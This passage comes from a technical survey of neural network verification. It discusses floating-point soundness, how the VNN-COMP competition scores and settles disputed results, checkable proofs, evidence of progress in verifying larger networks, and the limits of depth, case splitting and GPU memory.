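Rounding can make a correct proof false for the running network. Verifiers mostly reason about exact real numbers, while networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, which keep about seven significant digits. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, illustrate this with SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic it always rises as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it can fall:

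- At x = 15, the denominator is exactly 16 and the result is 0.9375.
- At x = 15.00000286, the denominator should be 16.00000286, but the computer rounds it to 16.00000381. The result is 0.93749994.

A proof that SoftSign never falls is therefore right about the formula and wrong about the program.

The order of the calculations also affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0. Doing the subtraction first gives 1. Fast routines for convolutional layers reorder sums like this, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on two machines. Manino and colleagues cite earlier research in which such differences were large enough to invalidate many verifiers' proofs.

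The verifier also rounds its own calculations. It can guard against the resulting errors by always rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for runs on a CPU, but they entered the 2026 competition using a machine with a graphics chip, so the claim may not cover all of the tool's answers there.

A user can reduce the risk from rounding by proving a slightly stronger property than necessary. If y ≤ 2.4 holds in exact arithmetic, rounding would have to add more than 0.1 to y to break y ≤ 2.5. To guarantee y ≤ 2.5, someone must also prove that rounding can't add that much.

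Mismatched software is harder to guard against, because the proof may be about a different network. One competition benchmark is based on learned indexes, which predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree of networks in which the first network's prediction determines which one runs next. Many verifiers can't handle this switching, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to do the same job, and a proof about that network doesn't apply to the tree.

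Even when the verifier checks the right network, the network's file leaves out details that affect the result. An ONNX file doesn't specify every number type and optimisation, and the C language leaves the exact behaviour of functions such as tanh to each mathematical library. Details like these have already made ordinary software fail, and Manino and colleagues mention a number-conversion error that destroyed a $370 million rocket.

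### Verifying the code itself

One way to deal with rounding and mismatched software is to verify the program that runs the network, rather than the network file. General software verifiers already check other C programs and model floating-point arithmetic bit by bit. Manino and colleagues tested whether eight of these verifiers could also handle neural network code.

Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 C programs, each with a property whose correct verdict is known. The programs range from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers established some verdicts by trying every input, which is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number because it has at most about 4.3 billion inputs. They built other programs so that the verdict was known in advance.

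Each tool ran with the settings its developers had chosen for the 2024 edition of SV-COMP, the yearly competition for software verifiers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the programs, an incorrect one for 3%, and no verdict for the remaining 86%. By these averages, about one in five verdicts was wrong, although the tools varied widely. No tool could reliably check more than one layer at a time.

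Missing library code was one possible cause, since a tool can't analyze tanh without the code that computes it. The researchers supplied implementations of the mathematical functions and ran the tools again, but the results barely improved.

Most of the tools improved dramatically between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out. The second version, released in late 2025, had a smaller effect. When the researchers tested versions of one tool, ESBMC, going back to 2018, some newer versions did worse than older ones.

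Users have to choose between software verifiers, which account for rounding but can't yet handle complete networks reliably, and dedicated neural network verifiers, which handle much larger networks but mostly assume exact arithmetic.

### How the competition settles disagreements

When one tool in VNN-COMP reports a proof and another reports a violation, the organisers settle the disagreement by running the network on the counterexample's input themselves, ignoring the output the tool recorded. If the network's output violates the property, the claimed proof is wrong.

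They have no similar test for a proof. A tool can answer "proved" without giving evidence, and the answer counts as correct unless someone produces a valid counterexample.

In 2025 even the test for counterexamples was unreliable. Wu (2025) told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some inputs broke a property on one machine but not on another, which the organisers had not noticed in earlier years. The organisers published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted a counterexample if it came within 10⁻⁶ of breaking the property. The table uses the figures from Kaulen and colleagues.

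| Tool | Accepted proofs, no tolerance | Accepted proofs, 10⁻⁶ tolerance | Incorrect, no tolerance | Incorrect, 10⁻⁶ tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |

Each tool got credit for the same number of counterexamples under both rules, so the results differed only on claimed proofs. The tolerance changed 433 of these from correct to incorrect, including 382 from SobolBox. In the overall ranking, only fifth and sixth place swapped.

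These reversals don't necessarily mean that the verifiers made mistakes, because a tolerance can make a true property look false. In the example network, y ≤ 2 is true, and y reaches exactly 2 at the input (1, 1). A real counterexample must have y above 2, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, y = 2 counts as one, so a verifier would lose points for a correct proof. A tolerance on the inputs causes the same problem by enlarging the box that the property covers.

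For 2026 the organisers adopted a stricter rule:

- The counterexample's input must lie exactly within the allowed set.
- The organisers compute the output on a CPU, using fixed software versions.
- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any claimed proof.
- If the output breaks the property only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't overrule a proof.

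Two tools can therefore give contradictory answers and both earn full points, and this seems to have happened. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances of a cruise-control benchmark, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each got credit for 17 counterexamples, so each must have contradicted at least one of α,β-CROWN's proofs, but no tool lost points.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. Fixing the software versions makes the verdicts repeatable, but another implementation could still give a different verdict on an input very close to the limit.

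### When nobody can contradict a proof

The lack of a test for proofs matters most when counterexamples are rare or hard to find. The clearest example is the 2026 vision transformer benchmark, on which ACT had 200 proofs, 77 more than any other tool. The benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. No tool found a counterexample during the competition, so ACT could not lose points even if some of its proofs were false.

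ACT's other results give some reason for doubt. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, which uses simpler networks, it proved 35 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. On a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits, where eight of the 72 properties are false, ACT got credit for one counterexample and received seven penalties. It may have reported the other seven false properties as proved, but seven invalid counterexamples would have led to the same penalties.

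On the networks built from 3-SAT formulas, ACT left 49 of the 50 true properties undecided. This is also evidence against the simplest explanation, that ACT reports a proof whenever its attack fails.

ACT's transformer result therefore shows only that no competitor found a counterexample within the time limit. Some or all of the proofs that only ACT produced may be correct. A much better test would be to run ACT on transformers with counterexamples that are known to the testers but hidden from the tool.

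The scoring has another weakness: SobolBox, the sampling tool, can earn full marks without proving anything. It reports a property as proved if the range of outputs it finds contains no violation. But this range always lies inside the true range, so SobolBox can declare a false property proved if its search misses a peak. Bound propagation, by contrast, gives a range that contains the true one.

In 2026 SobolBox scored 100 on two benchmarks. It settled all 60 instances for an aircraft-taxiing controller, 59 of them with "proofs", and all 32 instances of two-level lattice networks, 20 of them with "proofs". Several real verifiers proved the same properties, so SobolBox's answers were right. But the taxiing networks have only four inputs and the lattice networks only two, which makes it much easier for a search to find the extreme outputs. A tool can score 100 on these benchmarks with good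 guesses instead of proofs, so the scores give little reason to trust SobolBox on networks with more inputs.

A third benchmark, with networks that generate road images from five inputs, shows the risk. SobolBox got credit for nine proofs, one more than any real verifier, but it also gave two incorrect answers, and the penalties reduced its score to zero.

### Testing with hidden counterexamples

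Benchmark designers who know the right answers can recognise a false proof even when no competing tool finds a counterexample. *SoundnessBench*, the set of networks with hidden counterexamples from the first section, was built for this. The original experiments with it exposed bugs in leading verifiers, as well as bugs that the researchers had planted to test the benchmark.

The 2026 competition included a version with 60 instances and two image classifiers, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team.

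| Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 | 83.0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 | 39.6 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 | 26.4 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 | 26.4 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 | 20.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

The counterexamples were well hidden from a standard attack. SuperSimple, which uses one, found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

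The results are good evidence that most of these tools handled the two networks soundly. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 46 instances that no tool proved, so a tool that falsely claimed a proof on any of those 45 would probably have lost points. Vibecheck, PyRAT, CORA and SuperSimple received no penalties. But the networks use only standard operations that most verifiers support, so the benchmark doesn't test less common ones, where bugs may be more likely to go unnoticed.

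α,β-CROWN's one penalty was probably not for a false proof. It came on an instance that no other tool settled. Under the competition's rules, a claimed proof loses points only if someone has a valid counterexample, and nobody did. The likely explanation is that α,β-CROWN submitted a counterexample that failed the organisers' check. Without this penalty it would have finished ahead of Vibecheck on the benchmark.

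The organisers don't yet use known answers to decide scores. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. both list this as an idea for future competitions, along with more rigorous tests of soundness.

### Why the error counts are hard to read

Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 incorrect results in the 2026 regular track. The figure combines wrong answers with correct reports of a violation whose counterexample was missing or invalid.

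| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on sentence classification, the rest on many benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on hidden counterexamples |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT networks |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image generation |
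| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT networks |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Hidden counterexamples |

Agate's total mostly reflects the late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The tool may have correctly identified hundreds of false properties and lost points for each one.

NeuralSAT's count probably overstates its unsoundness too. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of its code, yet its incorrect results rose from 5, or 17 with the tolerance, to 94. Most of the increase came from the sentence-classification benchmark, which was also in the 2025 competition. If NeuralSAT had been producing false proofs there, other tools' counterexamples should have exposed many of them in 2025. The stricter check on counterexamples or the new property format is a more likely cause than 86 false proofs.

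The count of incorrect results can also understate a tool's errors, because a false proof is counted only if an attack finds a counterexample. Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no incorrect results, which is encouraging because other tools also attacked many of the properties they proved, but it doesn't show that they are sound.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier could instead write down its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. For a branch-and-bound verifier, the proof consists of the list of cases and a short calculation for each one. Here is a complete proof that y ≤ 2.5 in the example network:

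| Case | What is known about y | Input limits to add | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 | y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 | ½ × (x₁ ≤ 1) and ½ × (−x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | y = x₁ + x₂ | 1 × (x₁ ≤ 1) and 1 × (x₂ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | y = 2x₁ | 2 × (x₁ ≤ 1) | y ≤ 2 |

The checker confirms that the three cases cover every input, that the statements about y are valid, and that the multiplied inequalities add up to the conclusion. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers. If a bug produces multipliers that don't give the conclusion, the checker rejects the proof. The checker can also use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own.

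Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a case is a set of linear inequalities with no solution. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) used this result in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* to add checkable proofs to Marabou. On the ACAS Xu networks, Marabou produced a proof in almost all cases with little extra running time. Those networks are small, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much running time proofs would add for large image classifiers.

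*Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, by NeuralSAT's developers Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2025), proposes a proof format that different verifiers can share. Each proof records how the verifier split the problem into cases, as a tree of active and inactive neurons. The checker must then establish for itself that each final case contains no counterexample. This keeps the proof shorter but leaves more of the work to the checker.

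The main difficulty is the number of cases. Some of the searches described earlier ran to hundreds of thousands of cases, and one to about 1.5 billion. A proof may not have to record every case the search visited, but it must cover the whole input set. A verifier that uses cutting planes or clipping also has to justify each inequality it adds and each part of the box it removes.

If a checker has confirmed a verifier's proof, the user has to trust the checker but not the verifier's code. The proof applies only to the network and the arithmetic that the checker assumes. If the checker uses exact numbers, the proof doesn't cover rounding on the final device. It also doesn't cover any difference between the network file and the deployed software.

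VNN-COMP doesn't yet require proofs of this kind, but Ladner and colleagues describe requiring them as a longer-term goal. The organisers could then judge a result like ACT's 200 transformer proofs without waiting for someone to find a counterexample.

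## Are verifiers solving larger networks than before?

Verifiers handle much larger networks than they did in 2017, but the competition gives little evidence of further growth since 2022. Before 2017, specialised tools could verify networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. In 2022 the competition added VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (weights and biases). It is still the largest network whose size Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances in both 2025 and 2026. The clearest recent gains are faster answers on old networks and better results from some of the tools ranked below the leader.

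### Ways to measure scale

"Larger" could refer to any of five things:

- the number of parameters
- the number of unstable neurons, whose ReLUs a verifier may have to split
- the number of inputs that can vary
- the perturbation radius, or more generally the size of the input set
- the time a verifier needs for an answer

These can change independently. The small network from the first section computes y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). If each input can move by at most ε from (0.5, 0), both ReLU inputs lie between 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε. With ε = 0.2 they are always positive, so y = 2x₁ and the verifier has nothing to split. With ε = 0.3 both neurons are unstable, so the problem is harder even though the network has the same parameters.

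The competition reports list the number of parameters and inputs for most benchmarks but not the number of unstable neurons, probably because that number depends on the property and on how tightly a tool computes its bounds. The table shows that parameter count is a poor predictor of the results of α,β-CROWN, the 2026 winner.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
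| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |

VGG-16 is easier to verify than one might expect from its 138 million parameters, for two reasons. First, about 103 million of them are in a single layer, which connects 25,088 values to 4,096 neurons. Multiplying by such a large matrix takes memory and time, but the layer adds at most 4,096 unstable neurons. Second, while some properties allow all 150,528 input values to change, others change only one pixel, which is three values, so a proof covers a tiny set of inputs.

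The lattice networks have only two inputs, and their parameter count is inflated. Their designer combined several separate calculations into one fully connected network so that more tools could read it, and this added many zeros to the weight matrices.

Small input sets also make MetaRoom easier than the size of its networks suggests. This benchmark tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves slightly. The networks have up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 instances. But the camera movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a turn of 0.00025 degrees, are much smaller than those of a real robot's camera.

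The record number of inputs is 1.2 million, in a benchmark from Collins Aerospace. Four tools solved all six of its instances in 2026, but only by finding counterexamples. The results show that attacks work on inputs of that size, but they don't show whether the tools can prove properties of networks with that many inputs.

Most of the instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve in 2026 involve fairly small networks. Of the 209 regular-track instances it left unsolved, 168 are in four benchmarks whose networks all have fewer than 4 million parameters: the vision transformers, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and a set of fully connected image classifiers from the CORA team. It solved all but one of the 265 instances in four benchmarks that each include networks with at least 37 million parameters: VGG-16, the lattice networks, the image generators and the networks for computer systems.

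### ACAS Xu, the longest record

The ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks have the longest history of results on the same problems. Each network has about 13,000 parameters. In the competition, verifiers check four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 instances.

Some of the original checks took days or never finished. In 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 instances within the limit of 116 seconds per instance. A check that once took a full day and now finishes within that limit is at least 745 times faster. Newer hardware accounts for some of the speedup, since all three tools ran on a machine with a graphics chip, but the methods described earlier also avoid much computation. Not counting start-up, α,β-CROWN took about two seconds for many of the true properties and about a third of a second for many of the counterexamples.

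The tools still differ on one instance. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 12.9 seconds, PyRAT in 13.1, Vibecheck in 18.1, NeuralSAT in 43 and nnenum in 67. The other eight timed out.

Between the 2025 and 2026 reports, the listed time for α,β-CROWN on the first ACAS Xu instance fell from 8.45 seconds to 2.37, probably because start-up was no longer counted and not because the tool got faster. The 2025 times appear to include start-up, which Kaulen and colleagues measured at 6.0 seconds for this tool, while the 2026 times appear to leave it out. Without start-up, the 2025 time would be 2.45 seconds, about the same as in 2026.

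PyRAT did get faster, with its time on one instance falling from 76.1 seconds to 2.1. Start-up time accounts for only about 6 seconds of that difference. Much of the gain probably came from PyRAT's switch to a machine with a GPU.

ACAS Xu can measure little further progress, because three tools solved every instance in 2025 and its networks stay the same size. The results are good evidence that verifiers have become much faster on small networks with few inputs, but they don't establish how verifiers perform on large ones.

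### The same benchmarks a year apart

The winner solved 2,285 instances in 2024, 2,575 in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026. However, the regular track grew from 12 benchmarks to 16 and then 24 over the same years, so a tool that hadn't improved could have produced similar totals. α,β-CROWN solved 95% of the available instances in 2025 and 94% in 2026.

Twenty of the 2026 benchmarks also appeared in 2025 with the same number of instances, which allows a fairer comparison. The table shows how many instances the tools solved on eight of them and on all 20 combined. The median is the score of the fourth-best of the seven tools that entered both years, with a missing result counted as zero. The 2025 figures use the results without tolerance.

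| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN 2025 | α,β-CROWN 2026 | Median 2025 | Median 2026 | NeuralSAT 2025 | NeuralSAT 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 1 | 0 | – | 15 |
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 129 | 160 | 86 | 105 | 112 | 137 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 175 | 177 | 5 | 90 | 153 | 136 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 61 | 66 | 40 | 0 | 52 | 64 |
| CORA (image classifiers) | 180 | 153 | 152 | 143 | 140 | 152 | 151 |
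| MetaRoom | 100 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 99 | 98 |
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 150 | 150 | 137 | 136 | 146 | 149 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 186 | 186 | 185 | 183 | 186 | 183 |
| All 20 | 3,112 | 2,894 | 2,927 | 1,854 | 1,920 | – | – |

The table uses α,β-CROWN instead of the best tool in each row because NNV's 2025 results are poor evidence of what a sound verifier could do. NNV reported 190 proofs on CIFAR-100 that year, compared with α,β-CROWN's 100. But α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 29 of the 200 instances, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs contradicted one. The organisers counted 19 as wrong after allowing a small tolerance. NNV also reported proofs for 71 of the 72 YOLO instances in 2025. In 2026 it proved 93 properties on CIFAR-100 and had no result on YOLO. Its probabilistic mode may explain the 2025 figures.

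Across all 20 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN improved from 93.0% to 94.1%. CIFAR-100 accounts for 31 of the 33 additional instances, so the leading tool's visible progress comes almost entirely from that one benchmark.

#### Did the test stay the same?

The rules and hardware changed little. The 2024, 2025 and 2026 reports list the same three types of machine, and CIFAR-100 kept its limit of 100 seconds per instance. But the instances often changed. For example, in 2025 six tools solved all 62 instances of a benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts, and found 39 properties true and 23 false. In 2026 seven tools solved all 62 and found 45 true and 17 false, so the organisers must have used different instances. By the same reasoning, at least five other benchmarks changed, including VGG-16, which had one false property in 2025 and none in 2026.

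CIFAR-100 probably changed too, because its designers pick the images at random. With 200 images, chance alone would typically move a tool's result by four or five percentage points from one year to the next. α,β-CROWN's result rose by 15.5 points, which is too much to attribute to chance.

NeuralSAT ran the same code on the same type of machine in both years, yet its CIFAR-100 result rose by 12.5 points. Something about the test probably changed; perhaps the images were easier or the organisers ran it differently. Most of α,β-CROWN's rise may have the same cause.

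On TinyImageNet, the same check suggests the opposite. NeuralSAT solved 17 fewer instances than in 2025, while α,β-CROWN solved two more. If the new images were harder, α,β-CROWN may have improved by more than its score suggests. The check is rough, because NeuralSAT's results also vary a little for other reasons. It solved three fewer instances on ACAS Xu, where neither the problems nor its code had changed.

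#### The tools behind the leader

Other tools' results changed far more than α,β-CROWN's, with some rising and others falling. On the 20 recurring benchmarks, NNV went from 1,174 solved instances to 1,920, even though its doubtful CIFAR-100 and YOLO results had inflated the earlier figure. PyRAT went from 2,247 to 2,529. Its largest relative gain was on networks used in computer systems, where it solved 163 of 194 instances, up from 40. NeuralSAT solved almost the same number of these in both years (120 and 121), so PyRAT's gain probably came from changes to the tool, not from easier problems.

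CORA fell from 1,854 to 1,755 and nnenum from 1,594 to 1,377, so the median rose by only two percentage points, to 62%. On VGG-16, the largest network, the median tool solved one instance in 2025 and none in 2026, so a user who picks an ordinary verifier still can't expect it to handle that network.

The gap between first and second place has also narrowed. In 2024 the runner-up, PyRAT, solved 77% as many regular-track instances as the winner, α,β-CROWN. In 2025 NeuralSAT solved 95% as many, and in 2026 a new tool, Vibecheck, solved 98%. Brix and colleagues report that NeuralSAT and CORA lost points in 2024 for correct answers in the wrong format, which partly explains that year's larger gap. Even so, PyRAT and NNV both improved substantially after 2025.

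Comparisons that go back to 2022 are weaker still. CIFAR-100 had four networks that year, but its designers kept only two in the version used since 2024 to make the benchmark less complex. A higher percentage in 2026 than in 2022 would therefore not be evidence of progress on its own. VGG-16 is a safer long-term marker because its network has not changed. But it has only 18 instances, which change between years, so it can show that a tool handles a network of that size but very little about how quickly tools have improved.

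### How much of the competition is easy?

SuperSimple, the baseline that never splits a problem into cases, solved 1,551 (46%) of the 3,373 regular-track instances in 2026, while α,β-CROWN solved 94%. So nearly half of the instances need none of the search methods researchers have developed since branch and bound.

SuperSimple's 46% depends heavily on one benchmark. It solved 823 of the 1,080 sentence-classification problems, and these make up more than half of all the problems it solved. The networks in that benchmark have only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. If every benchmark counts equally, SuperSimple's average drops to 29%.

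This average probably understates what simple methods can do. SuperSimple had no result on the aircraft-parts benchmark, where seven tools solved every instance, or on MetaRoom, where eight tools solved at least 90%. These gaps are more likely due to a software problem than to difficulty. SuperSimple is also an imperfect measure of how easy a benchmark is because it did not use a graphics chip and made errors on the 3-SAT networks.

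Ladner and colleagues explain that one purpose of SuperSimple is to find benchmarks that are too easy to separate modern tools. The malware classifiers fit this description, since SuperSimple missed only one instance. The CORA classifiers are also uninformative, because almost every instance is either easy for a simple tool or too hard for the best one. SuperSimple solved 147 of the 180 instances, and the best tools solved 152. No leading tool solved the other 28 within the time limit, which averages 30 seconds.

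On many benchmarks, the best verifier can no longer improve its score. α,β-CROWN solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, and those 13 contain 2,166 instances, or 64% of the track. A better verifier could only solve these instances faster, which earns no extra points.

The yearly results are therefore a poor measure of growth in scale. If α,β-CROWN became able to verify networks ten times larger than VGG-16, its score on the current benchmarks would barely change. The results have been flat since 2025, but the methods may still be improving, because the competition contains few problems that would reveal an improvement. Most of those problems are in the five benchmarks where α,β-CROWN left more than ten instances unsolved.

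### Making old problems harder

Relusplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, creates harder verification problems from old ones. It takes a network and a property, and builds a new network that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. The correct answer stays the same, so if tools have already solved the original problem, the answer to the harder one is known.

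A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose the input z to a ReLU always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is active for every input, so ReLU(z) = z and the verifier needs no split. The same value can also be written with two ReLUs:

z = 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

At z = 3 this gives 2 + 1 − 0 = 3, and at z = 1 it gives 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. The function is the same, but both new neurons are unstable because z − 2 can be positive or negative. The usual linear bounds, with a lower slope of 0, now give an upper bound of z/2 + 1.5 instead of the exact value, z. At z = 1 this bound is 2, twice the true value. A verifier may have to split a neuron to recover the exact value, which it previously had without splitting.

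The example also gives another reason to distrust network size as a measure. The rewritten network has more neurons and takes longer to verify, but it does nothing the original didn't. Someone could use the same trick to inflate a network's size without making it more useful.

The 2026 benchmark has 120 instances. Some are original problems from ACAS Xu, fully connected MNIST classifiers and two older sets of CIFAR-10 problems. The rest are harder versions, which verifiers get three times as long to solve. The networks have between 13,000 and 625,000 parameters.

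| Tool | Solved in 2025 (of 220) | Solved in 2026 (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 171 (78%) | 120 (100%) |
| PyRAT | 77 (35%) | 94 (78%) |
| NNV | 4 (2%) | 57 (48%) |
| Vibecheck | – | 120 (100%) |
| NeuralSAT | – | 108 (90%) |
| SuperSimple | – | 52 (43%) |

The two sets of instances clearly differ, since the second has 100 fewer, so these results may not show rapid progress. All three tools that appear in both years improved by more than 20 percentage points, which suggests that the 2026 set was easier. SuperSimple, which can't split at all, solved 43% of it. The benchmark separated the tools below the top two much better than ACAS Xu does. But if it was meant to challenge the leading verifiers, the 2026 version failed, because two of them solved every instance.

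Relusplitter could still be useful for tracking progress. A benchmark designer could keep increasing the number of unstable neurons until current tools fail, then test later versions on the same networks. This would measure how well tools cope with more splitting, but not whether they can handle more inputs or larger perturbations, because the property stays the same.

### Tuning and tracking progress

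Developers can adjust their tools to each benchmark, which makes it harder to tell a better method from better settings. The settings might control how long to run the attack, whether to split inputs or neurons, and how many cases to process at once. Developers must choose these settings before the organisers publish the final instances, so they can't adjust a tool to a particular image. But they know the networks or the type of problem in advance, and many benchmarks return every year.

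Teams differ in how much they tune their tools for individual benchmarks. NNV's developers vary the sequence of methods by benchmark. Agate's developer changed only the number of cases processed at once, and only for large models. NeuralSAT's team reports no such tuning, so its results are probably closer to what a new user would get.

The ranking of verifiers can depend heavily on whether they run with default settings. In König's comparison, where every tool used its defaults, BaDNB beat α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-10. In the 2022 competition, where teams could tune their tools, α,β-CROWN dominated the others that used graphics chips. The two tests differed in other ways too, so tuning isn't the only explanation. Still, a competition score reflects how a tool performs when its own developers set it up, and an engineer with an unfamiliar network may get much worse results. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge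 this problem, describing SuperSimple as an indication of what non-experts can achieve.

Tuning also makes comparisons between years less reliable. Each year a team can study the previous year's instances and find settings that suit them. A tool could then improve on CIFAR-100 without getting better at verifying any other network. Such tuning may help someone who needs to verify many similar networks, but it doesn't mean the tool can verify larger ones.

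The organisers know that the competition isn't designed to measure progress. The 2025 and 2026 reports both list less tuning and scored benchmarks that track year-to-year progress as ideas for the future. The organisers had adopted neither by the end of the 2026 competition.

Much of what such a test needs is already available. The reports identify the exact version of almost every tool, and the benchmarks and evaluation platform are public. Researchers could run the 2023, 2024 and 2025 versions of α,β-CROWN on the 2026 instances, using one machine and the same time limits. All 24 regular benchmarks still come in the old property format, so older tools should be able to read most of them. Any difference in the results would then come from the tools and their settings, not from easier images.

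## What limits the size of network that can be verified?

Three things limit the size of network a verifier can handle. Its bounds get looser as the network gets deeper, unstable neurons multiply the cases it has to check, and the matrices it uses to compute bounds fill the GPU's memory. The network and the property being verified determine which limit it reaches first.

### Bounds loosen with depth

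Applying a layer that turns two values into their sum and their difference twice in a row doubles both values, so 20 such layers turn inputs between −1 and 1 into outputs between −1,024 and 1,024. Interval arithmetic doubles its limits at every layer and ends at about ±1,050,000, which is 1,024 times too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the general rule that interval widths grow like ρᵏ over k layers, where ρ is the spectral radius (long-run growth factor) of the weight matrix with every minus sign removed. In this example ρ is 2, while the true values grow by a factor of only √2 per layer on average.

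Linear bounds are exact here because the layers contain no ReLUs. At an unstable ReLU with input limits l and u, however, the upper line lies as much as −lu/(u − l) above the true value. This error is 1 for limits of ±2 and 2 for limits of ±4. If the limits in one layer are twice as wide as they should be, the error at those ReLUs doubles and widens the limits in the next layer.

Loose bounds also make stable neurons look unstable. In the network from the earlier sections, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 2, but linear bounds show only that y ≤ 3. A further neuron that computes ReLU(y − 2.5) would always be inactive, but the verifier would calculate that its input could reach 0.5. The verifier would therefore relax the neuron unnecessarily and might later split on it.

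Tighter relaxations slow this growth, but the convex relaxation barrier limits how much they can. The affine-image method of Chiu and colleagues fits into the usual backward pass, so a verifier could in principle use it at every layer, not only the first.

### Each level of splitting can double the cases

If a proof needs k levels of splitting in every branch, the verifier has to settle 2ᵏ cases. A verifier that becomes 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more levels in the same time. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, clipping removed up to 96% of the cases, which is equivalent to removing fewer than five levels.

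Real searches are less regular than this because some branches end early, but the calculation shows why large gains in speed can produce only small gains in the size of network that can be verified. A deeper network or a larger perturbation radius usually means more unstable neurons and looser bounds, so a proof needs more levels of branching. Because verification is NP-complete, it is unlikely that any method could avoid this growth on every network.

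### Matrices fill the GPU's memory

Computing linear bounds takes much more memory than running a network. Running the network requires only its weights and one list of values per layer, but the verifier stores a matrix with a row for each neuron it is bounding and a column for each neuron in the layer that the backward pass has reached. For two layers of 10,000 neurons, that is 100 million numbers, or 400 megabytes. For two layers of 100,000 neurons, it is 40 gigabytes, well above the 24 gigabytes on the competition's larger GPU. Software can save space by skipping zeros and stable neurons, but wide layers still need a lot of memory.

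Verifiers can run out of memory on convolutional networks with few parameters, because these networks reuse the same weights across an image and so can still have many neurons. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on residual networks, in which some connections skip layers. One network with 12 residual blocks has 627,000 neurons but only 230,000 parameters, which take up less than a megabyte. On a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT ran out of memory on all ten properties tested for this network. Both could handle networks with up to nine blocks.

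### Dividing the work between two GPUs

One response is to use more GPUs. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two techniques from the training of large AI models to α,β-CROWN and its bounding library. Both involve sharding, or dividing a matrix between GPUs.

The first technique splits the computation between two GPUs. Each GPU holds half of the weights and half of the bounding matrices, does its share of the multiplication, and adds its result to the other's. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, peak memory fell from 26.8 gigabytes on a single GPU to 13.5 gigabytes on each of two.

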